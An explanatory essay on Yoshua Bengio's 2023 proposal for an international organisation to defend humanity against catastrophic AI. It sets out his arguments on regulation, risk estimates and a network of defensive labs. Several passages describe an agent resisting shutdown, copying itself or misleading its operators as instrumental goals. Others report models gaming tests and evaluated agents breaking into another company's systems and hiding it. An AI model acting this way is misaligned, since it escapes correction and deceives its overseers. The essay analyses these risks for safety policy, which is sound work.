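# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 proposal for an organization to defend humanity against AI

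## What did Bengio say in the Bulletin interview?

In October 2023, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for an international "humanity defense organization" to protect people against catastrophic artificial intelligence. The phrase comes from the headline of the science writer Susan D'Agostino's interview with him in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023). Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons, and it now also covers other man-made threats of comparable scale. WIRED ran the interview too. The aggregator Best of AI (2023) dates the interview to 18 October, and it was out by 19 October, when the Bulletin's newsletter carried it.

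Bengio is known for his work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI, in which large networks of simple computing units learn patterns from data instead of following a programmer's rules. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the Mila research institute in Quebec, and won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, according to the Journal of Democracy's author page *Yoshua Bengio*. Journalists call the three men the "godfathers" of AI. In a 2023 profile, TIME traced modern language models to Bengio's 2003 work, which showed that a network could pick up the patterns of human language by learning to predict the next word. He had helped build the field he was warning about, and much of what he said and wrote in 2023 concerns how hard he found this.

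### From ChatGPT to the interview

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that month, an open letter asked AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio was the first signatory, and Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak also signed. Bengio told the New Yorker Radio Hour that the signatories had wanted to halt only work on the very powerful systems, not all AI research. He saw a real risk that such systems could disrupt democracies in the short term, and that people could lose control of their successors in the years after.

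At the end of May he signed a second, much shorter statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected the calls for delay. In July Bengio (2023) testified to a US Senate subcommittee about risks ranging from threats to democracy and national security to the loss of human control over the future.

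By the time D'Agostino spoke to him, Bengio had been in the news for half a year, and some of the coverage had attributed words to him that he didn't recognize. The Bulletin's editors wrote that the conversation covered attention-grabbing headlines about AI, taboos among AI researchers, and why the best of those researchers may disagree. Bengio had already responded to one such headline in a blog post of 12 August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which is also his fullest account of how he changed his mind.

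In a 31 May headline, the BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that he never made that statement to the BBC or anyone else. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people on the inside, especially for someone who had built a career and an identity around bringing something useful to humanity. *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023), a Fortune report on the same interview, quotes the remark about emotional challenge but also quotes him as saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going." Bengio does not mention this second remark in his post. Perhaps he objected to the way the headline tied the word to his life's work, or perhaps he remembered the conversation differently. He writes that he was changing his mind about whether the direction of his research still matched his values.

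### The change of mind

Bengio writes that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he gave no thought to whether his work might have dual uses, both helpful and harmful. He was looking for a few simple principles that might explain intelligence, as the laws of physics explain matter, and his results were so far from human abilities that the question did not come up. He began to think about the social effects of deep learning once industry adopted it. He took part in the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. But the remedies he had in mind were modest, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

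Bengio had also read a draft of *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. In the book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that catastrophe could come from misalignment, a gap between what people want from an AI and what it pursues. A misaligned AI is like a call center clerk who is paid per finished call and so hangs up on difficult customers. Bengio followed the reasoning but carried on as before. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his own lab were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He expected society to collect large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also thought it was hard to design safety mechanisms for machines that would probably look nothing like the current ones.

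ChatGPT gradually changed Bengio's mind. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. The best systems had largely mastered language, which neither he nor many of his colleagues had expected. They still seemed to lack "system 2," the psychologists' name for slow, deliberate reasoning. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress there too. As far as Bengio could tell, OpenAI had achieved this without any new design principle, by adding computing power and by training for longer or on better data. He had also spent more than two years working on a method that might give AI this kind of reasoning. All this led him to lower his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

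Besides the shorter timetable, Bengio worried about how easily someone could turn an apparently harmless language model to malicious ends, either by prompting it cleverly or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on a small amount of data. The program AutoGPT had shown that it was just as easy to turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. When he began to read the work on AI safety, he came to what he calls a critically important conclusion, that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. In this literature, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, even if they know exactly what it should do.

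Little of this argument was new. Russell's case had been available for four years, and by his own account Bengio had understood it. In early 2023 he began to expect superhuman AI (AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks) sooner, so he no longer had grounds for leaving the problem to somebody else. His concern about superhuman AI is therefore only about as firm as that forecast. His concern about misuse depends on it much less, since a malicious person can do harm with a system well short of human level.

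Bengio says the shift was also emotional. He told TIME in late August that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone." In the blog post he writes about a grandchild, then 20 months old, and admits that some days he would like to brush the subject aside. He thinks comfort had kept him from facing the evidence, though a sceptic could conclude that fear had got ahead of it. Bengio (2026) was harsher about himself three years later in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter to fellow researchers. He described his earlier attitude as motivated reasoning, saying he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. The letter is a piece of campaigning, and this account of his past suits its purpose, but it agrees with the August 2023 post, where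 he already wrote of "looking the other way."

### The taboo, and why experts disagree

If one eminent researcher could avoid thinking about the risks for years, others presumably could too, and the taboo may help explain why. Bengio later told University Affairs, in *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, that before 2023 many people had worried about the risks but kept quiet "for fear of being judged." A researcher who talks about extinction may look foolish to colleagues. The blog post describes a more private pressure. Bengio argues that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so it hurts to consider that the work may contribute to something terribly destructive, and they settle for a reassuring argument. He recalls that it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge might be dangerous or whether some code should not be widely shared. Bengio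 was well placed to form this impression of his field, but it is one man's impression. A taboo is hard to measure from the inside, and researchers who stay silent may just not be worried.

Bengio uses the same psychology to explain why rational researchers who share humanist values disagree so much. Confirmation bias and self-serving bias affect everyone, he says, including himself. He draws a comparison with machine learning, where two models can fit the same past data equally well and still make very different predictions about cases without data. Someone who commits to either model will be overconfident about those cases, and the Bayesian remedy is to keep every model consistent with the facts and combine their predictions. Applied to AI risk, this rules out both certainty of doom and dismissal of the whole subject as science fiction, which, he points out, is what nuclear power and spaceflight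 once were.

The post's second explanation, which seems the better of the two, is that caution means one thing in science and another in making decisions. Bengio credits this point to the governance researcher Allan Dafoe. As an example, Bengio describes a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. People who agree on the odds can therefore still disagree about what to do. Bengio thinks this is especially hard for AI researchers because they are used to running experiments before drawing conclusions, and there are no statistics from past experience with machines more capable than people.

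Neither explanation answers LeCun, whose disagreement is about substance. In a *Scientific American* article that Pringle quotes, LeCun and a coauthor argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said primates have both because evolution tied the two together, but intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to rule any more than horns do. LeCun was also willing to regulate products, but he thought regulating research and development would only hold back the knowledge that makes the technology safer. A reader can accept everything Bengio says about bias and still find LeCun persuasive, because both camps can be biased and that doesn't settle which is right. However, the argument about dominance applies only to machines that would seek power of their own accord, and doesn't address the danger of a person who already has that drive acquiring an intelligent machine.

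### Power, regulation and the defense organization

In the interview, Bengio also warned about the concentration of AI in a few companies. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, a short news report on the interview, reports his reasoning that such companies could come to dominate the economy and that political control might follow. He had this concern before his change of mind. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he lists the concentration of expertise, power and capital among the problems he had discussed in the past, along with discrimination and bias. Solving misalignment would not remove the concern, because an owner who wanted to rule could still use an AI that did exactly what the owner wanted. According to the summary at Best of AI, Bengio argues that even safe AI systems could threaten democracy because they would be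 so powerful.

Bengio had limited hopes for regulation. In the one passage that The Decoder quotes directly, he says regulation can make catastrophes less likely, which he equates with delaying the moment "when something really bad is going to happen," and that it might also reduce the damage. He does not say there that it can prevent such an event. He still supported regulation, and in May he had asked for governments to register and audit the companies that build powerful models, as they do with makers of aircraft and medicines.

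Bengio's answer is the defense organization, but the accounts of the interview contain very little about it. The Decoder reports that an organization to defend humanity could help to mitigate the risks. Best of AI, which is less dependable because its summary contains no direct quotations, gives the purpose as protection against events that could destroy humanity, and separately mentions international treaties modeled on those for nuclear weapons. Bengio does not name a member state, a budget, a legal basis or a chain of command in either account, or explain whether the organization would inspect laboratories, build its own AI or give orders to anyone. The Bulletin's editors took their headline from the idea but left it out of the sentence beneath.

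The word "defense" implies that some dangerous AI systems will exist even if regulators try to prevent them. Bengio uses the term "rogue AI" for a powerful and dangerous AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them. A defense would have to work in both cases and be ready beforehand. Bengio doesn't say in the interview how the organization would be designed, but his other writing from those months describes an institution that might provide this defense. TheEssay most relevant here, *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the Journal of Democracy in October 2023, proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies.

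## Why did he think regulation would not be enough?

Bengio wanted strict regulation of AI and also expected some of it to fail. He set out his reasons most fully in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. Together with his Senate testimony and blog posts from the same year, they make an argument in five steps:

1. Superhuman AI may arrive within years.
2. Nobody can yet guarantee that such a system will do what its makers intend.
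3. Regulation will lower the risk, but somebody will evade it, ignore it or get it wrong.
4. A catastrophe would be so large that even a small remaining risk is unacceptable.
5. Humanity therefore needs a "Plan B," a defense that still works once a dangerous AI exists.

The lack of a guarantee matters mainly for accidents, because people could still misuse an AI that obeys them. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Bengio treated technical control and political misuse as separate challenges.

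### How soon?

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a Senate subcommittee that human-level AI could plausibly arrive within a few years to a couple of decades. He worried most about the short end of that range, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need more than five years to prepare. In August he was 90% confident in a range of 5 to 20 years. Two months earlier, when writing about superhuman AI, he had been 95% confident in the same range, so the percentages are probably strong hunches rather than calculations.

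Bengio had firmer grounds for thinking such AI possible than for predicting when it would arrive. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of May 2023, he reasons that brains are biological machines, so other machines could in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would pull ahead, because its copies could pool what each had learned. It could also draw far more power, about a million watts for a cluster of 10,000 AI chips, against about 12 for a brain. He based his timetable on the surprise of ChatGPT and on his sense that researchers were close to reasoning, the missing ingredient. According to the testimony, LeCun agreed with him on both the shorter timetable and the missing ingredient, so their disagreement in 2023 was not mainly about dates.

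Bengio's range runs from 2028 to 2043, counting from 2023. A later warning of his falls within that range. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's fear that machines with their own "preservation goals" could put humanity at risk of extinction within ten years.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not choose a date. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. A marked slowdown would make the late end of Bengio's range, or a date beyond it, more likely, and an acceleration would make the early end more likely. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for this series of reports to give governments a shared base of evidence.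 Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio responds to people who think AGI is a long way off. He says that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and that nobody can honestly rule out AGI arriving early. That is a good reason to start work on them early. A long wait would still weaken the case for a Plan B, because governments would have more time to make ordinary regulation work.

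### From an ordinary task to self-preservation

The testimony describes three ways in which AI could cause major harm. A person might use it as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen or a computer virus. AI might also do damage its operators didn't intend, for example if a loan program discriminates against people of color, or if officers in a nuclear crisis trust a subtly faulty recommendation. Or people might lose control of an AI whose goal includes or implies keeping itself running.

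Bengio expected senators to find loss of control the hardest risk to believe, and he told them that it "may sound like science fiction." An AI could resist being shut down without fearing death. Suppose a company instructs a capable AI agent to run its delivery network for a year at the lowest possible cost. The agent compares plans and picks the one most likely to achieve that goal. If a technician switches it off in March, it can save no more money after that, so plans in which the technician fails to switch it off score higher. The agent now has a reason to avoid being shut down, even though nobody mentioned survival. Copying itself to other computers, acquiring money or misleading the technician may raise the score for the same reason. Researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for reaching almost any other goal.

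The conclusion holds only if the agent plans far enough ahead for a shutdown to matter, knows that a shutdown is possible and has some way to prevent it. The agent must also lack a stronger goal of letting people intervene, which is the condition LeCun has disputed. In a 2019 exchange on Facebook, Stuart Russell described a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if someone switches it off. Bengio, who had not yet changed his mind about the danger, asked LeCun for his response. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

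Bengio's 2024 essay explains why he doesn't trust the safeguards. Engineers can give an AI a main goal and a set of safety rules, but they have to write the rules in ordinary language, which is never complete. If the AI can't easily achieve the goal within the rules, it will tend to look for readings of the rules that allow the goal, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes. Engineers also don't write a modern AI's behavior directly, only set up how it learns, which makes unwanted goals hard to find. And somebody could leave the safeguards out on purpose. Bengio thinks a small minority of people might welcome AI overlords and give a machine the goal of survival.

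LeCun shows that a careful designer might avoid the problem, but Bengio's concern applies if even one designer is careless or malicious, so the performance of real safeguards matters a great deal. In February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Models had also become more likely to recognize when they were being tested and to find loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Bengio and his colleagues thought there was too little evidence to say whether these tendencies would lead to loss of control.

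Their evidence stops at December 2025. The following summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, said in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that the way developers now train agents can give them unintended goals, leading them to break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

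The incident counts against LeCun's argument, because OpenAI is among the most experienced developers in the world and its precautions still failed, but people did stop the agents. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its verdict isn't fully independent of him, although the panel has 40 members. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions."

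### Where regulation leaks

Bengio thought governments could reduce the risk from AI. In the testimony he names four factors that determine whether an AI can cause major harm, and he treats each as something public policy can restrict.

| Factor | What it means | Examples of what governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or modify powerful AI, and under what oversight | License people and companies, as with airline pilots |
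| Misalignment | How far the AI's goals depart from what its operators and society want | Require independent audits; ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
| Raw intellectual power | How well the AI understands the world and makes plans, given its algorithms, computing power and data | Register systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Scope of actions | How much the AI can affect, and how well society can limit the harm | Restrict what highly capable AI can do on the internet |

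These measures depend on people complying, and in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* Bengio lists reasons some won't. Some countries will have weak rules or none. Companies and armies may skimp on safety when competing. Terrorists and organized criminals will ignore the rules on purpose, and other people will break them through negligence. Lawmakers may also choose the wrong rules or act too late, since nobody knows the best way to evaluate the risks. A failure in one country could harm all the others, because computer viruses, like biological ones, can spread across borders.

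Much of what Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 fits this list. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and users can more easily remove its safeguards. Criminals and state-associated attackers were already using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It was hard to know how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still held novices back. These findings are good evidence that dangerous capabilities spread and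 that rules lag behind, but much weaker evidence that a catastrophe will follow.

Some critics reply that companies already have good reason to build well-behaved AI and that existing laws cover the rest. In the 2024 essay, Bengio answers that profit has conflicted with the public interest before, as with fossil fuel companies and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Others say that international treaties won't work. He concedes that treaties are difficult and says that they need a common interest and a way to verify that everyone complies. Verification is especially hard for software, which is easy to alter and hide. He sees some hope in advanced chips that would run only approved code, but admits that this method could fail if someone found a far cheaper way to train AI. His answer is "defense in depth," which means layering several imperfect protections. Although the objections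 to treaties weaken his case for them, they also support his case for a Plan B.

LeCun's objection to regulating research is harder for Bengio to answer, because Bengio's proposals would restrict some research. In his testimony, he suggested strict requirements or bans on highly advanced AI built with methods known for producing unexpected goals, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), until there is clear evidence of safety. Such a ban would slow the dangerous work, but it could also slow the search for remedies. Bengio expects the first effect to be larger, but neither he nor LeCun has measured them.

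### What does a delay buy?

In the interview, as The Decoder quotes it, Bengio said regulation can "reduce the probabilities of catastrophes or, equivalently, push back the time" of a disaster. To illustrate how the two can be equivalent, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% every year. The expected wait is then 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If regulation halves the yearly chance to 1%, the expected wait doubles to 100 years and the ten-year chance falls to about 10%.

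This works only if the yearly risk stays constant, and Bengio expects AI to become more capable. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and doubles every two years. Halving it at every date would then delay its rise by only two years. Regulation that would have gained half a century under a constant risk would gain very little here, unless people used the time to find a way to stop the rise.

Bengio's June 2023 FAQ has a formula that shows where a second line of defense would help. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities, each on the assumption that society does nothing new:

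- A: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone makes such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defenses prevent the catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

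The middle part is the chance that B or C or both happen, treating them as independent. With made-up values of 50% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 90% for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1, or 2.2%. Regulation that halves B and C lowers the risk to about 1.2%, better defenses that raise D from 90% to 95% lower it to 1.1%, and doing both lowers it to about 0.6%. A Plan B is attractive because it multiplies the benefit of regulation, but this assumes that the two protections fail for different reasons. A sudden jump in AI capability, the scenario Bengio says concerns him most, could defeat both at once.

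The interview quotation continues with another option, to "minimize the amplitude of what may happen." This means limiting the damage, which is different from making the event less likely or delaying it. The FAQ mentions pathogen detection as one use for safe AI. An early warning wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a virus, but fewer people might die. If a disaster with a 2% yearly chance would kill a million people, the average toll is 20,000 deaths a year. Halving either the chance or the number of deaths lowers that average to 10,000, but halving the deaths leaves the disaster just as likely. The difference is especially clear for extinction, because a defense that lets some people survive prevents it even if the disaster still happens.

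### Do tiny probabilities prove too much?

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio writes that even "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe" is unacceptable. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because almost any large undertaking has some small chance of contributing to a war or a pandemic. It would also forbid a defense organization that built superhuman AI, which would certainly carry some risk of catastrophe. Critics compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists, however weak the evidence, because the possible loss is infinite.

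By 2024 Bengio had a better argument, based on a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. That is far too high for a Pascal's wager. His argument also doesn't need an infinite loss, because many outcomes short of extinction would be bad enough. The survey collected opinions about something that has never happened, and Bengio says such numbers should not drive policy alone. He compares them to economists' long-range predictions, which are worth something when taken together. In the FAQ he also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain" and says that if a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to study it. If the risk is several percent, a Plan B looks like ordinary insurance, and people can debate its cost and side effects as they would with any other policy.

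People can also disagree about whether such a defense would work. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun was confident that a machine designed solely to neutralize a dangerous one would win, given similar computing power. Bengio was less sure. Replying in 2024 to people who expect good AIs to outnumber and defeat bad ones, he said that "we should definitely try," but that the result depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage. A rogue AI could choose a weapon that favors the attacker, such as a pathogen that it develops secretly and releases everywhere at once, while the defenders are still looking for a cure.

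## How would the organization work, and what could go wrong?

Bengio's fullest plan for defending humanity against AI is the network of laboratories described in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. The details below come from that essay and from statements he wrote for US officials in 2023, not from his interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The network appears to be what he meant by a "humanity defense organization", but this is an inference from their shared purpose and timing.

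Bengio had already outlined the network in his Senate testimony that July, where his third recommendation was to invest immediately in countermeasures, which he later called a Plan B. He wanted highly secure laboratories in several countries to do this work under multilateral oversight, with outside audits. He expected a network with diverse lines of research to be more efficient and robust than one central laboratory. In August he told a US advisory committee, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), that the laboratories would run much like academic ones, except that their work would be classified and they could afford the computing power and the talent. When the essay came out, he wrote in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* that the plan depended on strong democratic governance and on avoiding both excessive concentration of power and a single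 point of failure, meaning one laboratory, company or state whose failure would defeat the whole defense.

### An AI to fight an AI

Bengio asks readers to imagine armies of AI trolls that study the people they are trying to influence, or millions of computer viruses that attack together. Today's cybersecurity assumes human attackers. He reasons that people facing an enemy smarter than they are need help that is also smarter than they are. The laboratories would therefore build defensive AI systems that detect or resist such attacks and are at least as capable as the attacker.

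Bengio warns that the defender could itself become the danger if someone seized it or its operators lost control of it, and nothing guarantees that even the laboratories he proposes would be safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio had co-written with ten others, considered an international body that would hold advanced AI and use it for protection, for example to repair weak points in critical infrastructure. The paper warned that such an AI "may pose an exceptional misuse risk," because engineers would probably build it from a highly capable general-purpose model. An AI that can find flaws in a power grid's software for repair could also find them for an attacker. The paper proposed a clear mandate, strict control over the model's files, and possibly the exclusion of states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends.

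Bengio's answer was to make progress on control first. In December he told senators, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), that without such progress "we must not precipitate an AI race." But the laboratories don't control the timetable. If a company or an army builds a dangerous AI before anyone solves the control problem, they must either fall behind it or build something they can't trust. The essay doesn't resolve this dilemma, but Bengio mentions that an AI that can't act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, and a nonprofit could accept that trade-off more easily than a company.

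### Secret research, shared benefits

The laboratories would not publish their defensive methods, because an attacker, or a rogue AI with internet access, could then design a way around them. The laboratories would also keep any advances in AI capabilities secret. Bengio expects the makers of a rogue AI to work from the latest published research, so laboratories with unpublished advances should have the stronger AI.

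A finding from October 2026 supports his worry about publication. Firefox's developers publish security fixes for the web browser before users receive them in an update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, reports that the freely downloadable model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. But a fix protects people only once they install it, so developers can't keep it hidden forever. Secret laboratories would also be unable to keep a defense hidden once they deployed it across many countries.

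Secrecy also keeps out scientists who might catch a mistake. In his testimony, Bengio proposes to limit this problem by opening research on safety and governance to everyone and classifying only some countermeasures. Auditors would check the secret part, and he expects the laboratories to share some safety methods with the world. The boundary would be hard to draw because a technique for keeping a defensive AI under control is safety research but also part of the defense, and an enemy could study it.

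If the laboratories also produce a safe capability that is useful for medicine or the climate, Bengio wants them to share it with universities and industry. Since such discoveries may also have harmful uses, somebody would again have to decide which are safe to release, and the essay doesn't say who.

### Why several democracies?

Bengio gives three reasons for spreading the work. Computer viruses cross borders, so governments may have to deploy defenses together. If a single democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being one, all of humanity could be in danger, but partners with comparable AI could maintain a balance. Research groups also make faster progress when they try different approaches and share their results, through a mild rivalry that he calls "coopetition."

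Bengio warns that safety policy can itself concentrate power. If licensing lets only a few laboratories work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control those laboratories may become too powerful. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues similarly warn that centralizing control in a single international AI laboratory could, at worst, make it easier for an oppressive or illegitimate government to monopolize the technology. Bengio's network is less exposed to this risk than one central laboratory, as long as no single member can take over the rest.

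Bengio's case for admitting only democracies is more mixed. He extends his Bayesian comparison to governments, arguing that a dictator commits to one interpretation while a democracy weighs all the plausible ones. This overrates democracies, because their governments can also act on a single confident reading of the evidence, as the United States and Britain did over Iraq's weapons in 2003. He argues more convincingly that an authoritarian regime is likely to put its own power ahead of the risks to everyone else.

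Leaving countries out could provoke them. Ho and colleagues note that a club of like-minded states makes decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. Elliot Jones, writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, adds that most leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China, whose rivalry makes an international body harder to start now than after the Second World War. In his August statement, Bengio suggested as members "maybe Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If that alliance ran a secret program to build superhuman AI, it would look very much like an arms program to the Chinese government.

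Bengio replied in the same statement that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China on common standards, including a promise by each side not to use powerful AI to attack the other or destabilize its government or economy. The essay also proposes forbidding the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance. Both are sensible, but China would have to trust these commitments without being able to see the research.

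### Five laboratories, five chances of an accident

More laboratories also mean more places where something can go wrong. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that each laboratory has a 2% chance of producing a rogue AI. If five laboratories fail independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

That is almost five times the risk from one laboratory. Bengio answers that the rogue would face several good AIs at least as capable as it is. If they contain it with probability *c*, the chance of an uncontained rogue is 9.6% × (1 − *c*). This is lower than the 2% risk from a single undefended laboratory only if *c* is above about 79%. Nobody has evidence about the value of *c*.

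The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, which is less likely if the laboratories share their work. Bengio wants them to share their progress so that the defenders can match a rogue AI, but laboratories that train their AIs in the same way may build the same hidden flaw into all of them. Suppose that half of each laboratory's 2% risk comes from a common flaw. There is then a 1% chance that all five AIs go rogue together, leaving no good AI to stop them, so the total risk cannot fall below 1%, however well the defenders contain separate accidents. If the failures were independent, containing 95% of rogues would reduce the risk to about 0.5%. The diverse research directions in Bengio's testimony would help, but sharing more would still make the AIs more alike as well as stronger.

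The example so far leaves out the rogue AIs that the laboratories exist to fight. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of producing one. Adding five laboratories raises the chance of at least one rogue from any source to about 19%. But if the network contains four out of five rogues, the chance of an uncontained one drops to under 4%, compared with 10% if there were no defense. The network is therefore easier to justify if the outside danger is large, because if it is small, the laboratories could be the main source of risk.

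### Who pays, and who is in charge?

The laboratories would be independent nonprofits with a single mission, funded mostly by governments. Bengio concedes that a company could probably raise money faster. But its investors would want a growing market share, and it would keep important discoveries from its competitors, which could leave one company far ahead of everyone else. Governments, however, might be tempted to use the AI against other countries or against political opponents at home.

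Bengio proposes that democracies negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such uses. An umbrella organization would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool computing power and part of the money. It would work with a globally representative body that sets safety rules for all countries, including those outside the network. A link to an institution such as the United Nations would help keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries at the expense of the Global South. In December, Bengio added a board with members from civil society, universities and other countries.

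State funders could still take control. The laboratories would depend on governments for most of their money, and they would work closely with national security agencies to understand threats and deploy defenses. Those agencies could apply pressure in many ways without breaking any rules. Joint funding is a reasonable protection against one ambitious government, but a weaker one against all the members acting together, and they might all want to lift the ban on military use in a confrontation with a common rival.

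Jones worries more about companies, whose research has far outpaced the public sector's. A new public institution would probably not have the most capable AI and would depend on companies for information about it. It would also need scarce chips, and good researchers might not want to work on less advanced AI. Ho and colleagues feared that an international safety project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), such a project might also give leading companies less reason to do their own safety research. Both papers suggest dual appointments, so that researchers could work for both the project and a company.

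*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a new public laboratory would trail the companies by two or three generations of models unless the companies paused. Such a lag would be a serious problem for Bengio's plan, because its defense relies on superior intelligence. The post also argues that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, not research. Bengio also asked for regulation, so the disagreement is about priorities. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who supports a joint international laboratory, concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea has a low "policy readiness level."

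### Can defenders stay ahead?

By late 2026 researchers could measure part of the lead that Bengio's plan requires. Companies keep their best models closed, meaning people can use them only through the company's own service, where the company can monitor and block misuse. An attacker who wants to escape those controls has to wait until open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes this delay as preparation time for defenders.

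Open-weight models are three or four months behind closed ones overall. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had found an average gap of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap has been fairly stable.

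The delay is somewhat longer in cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, against a company network with no active defenders. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry used a different index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), so his figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again since AISI's tests.

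Defenders have a lead, but they must use it within months. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned about the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

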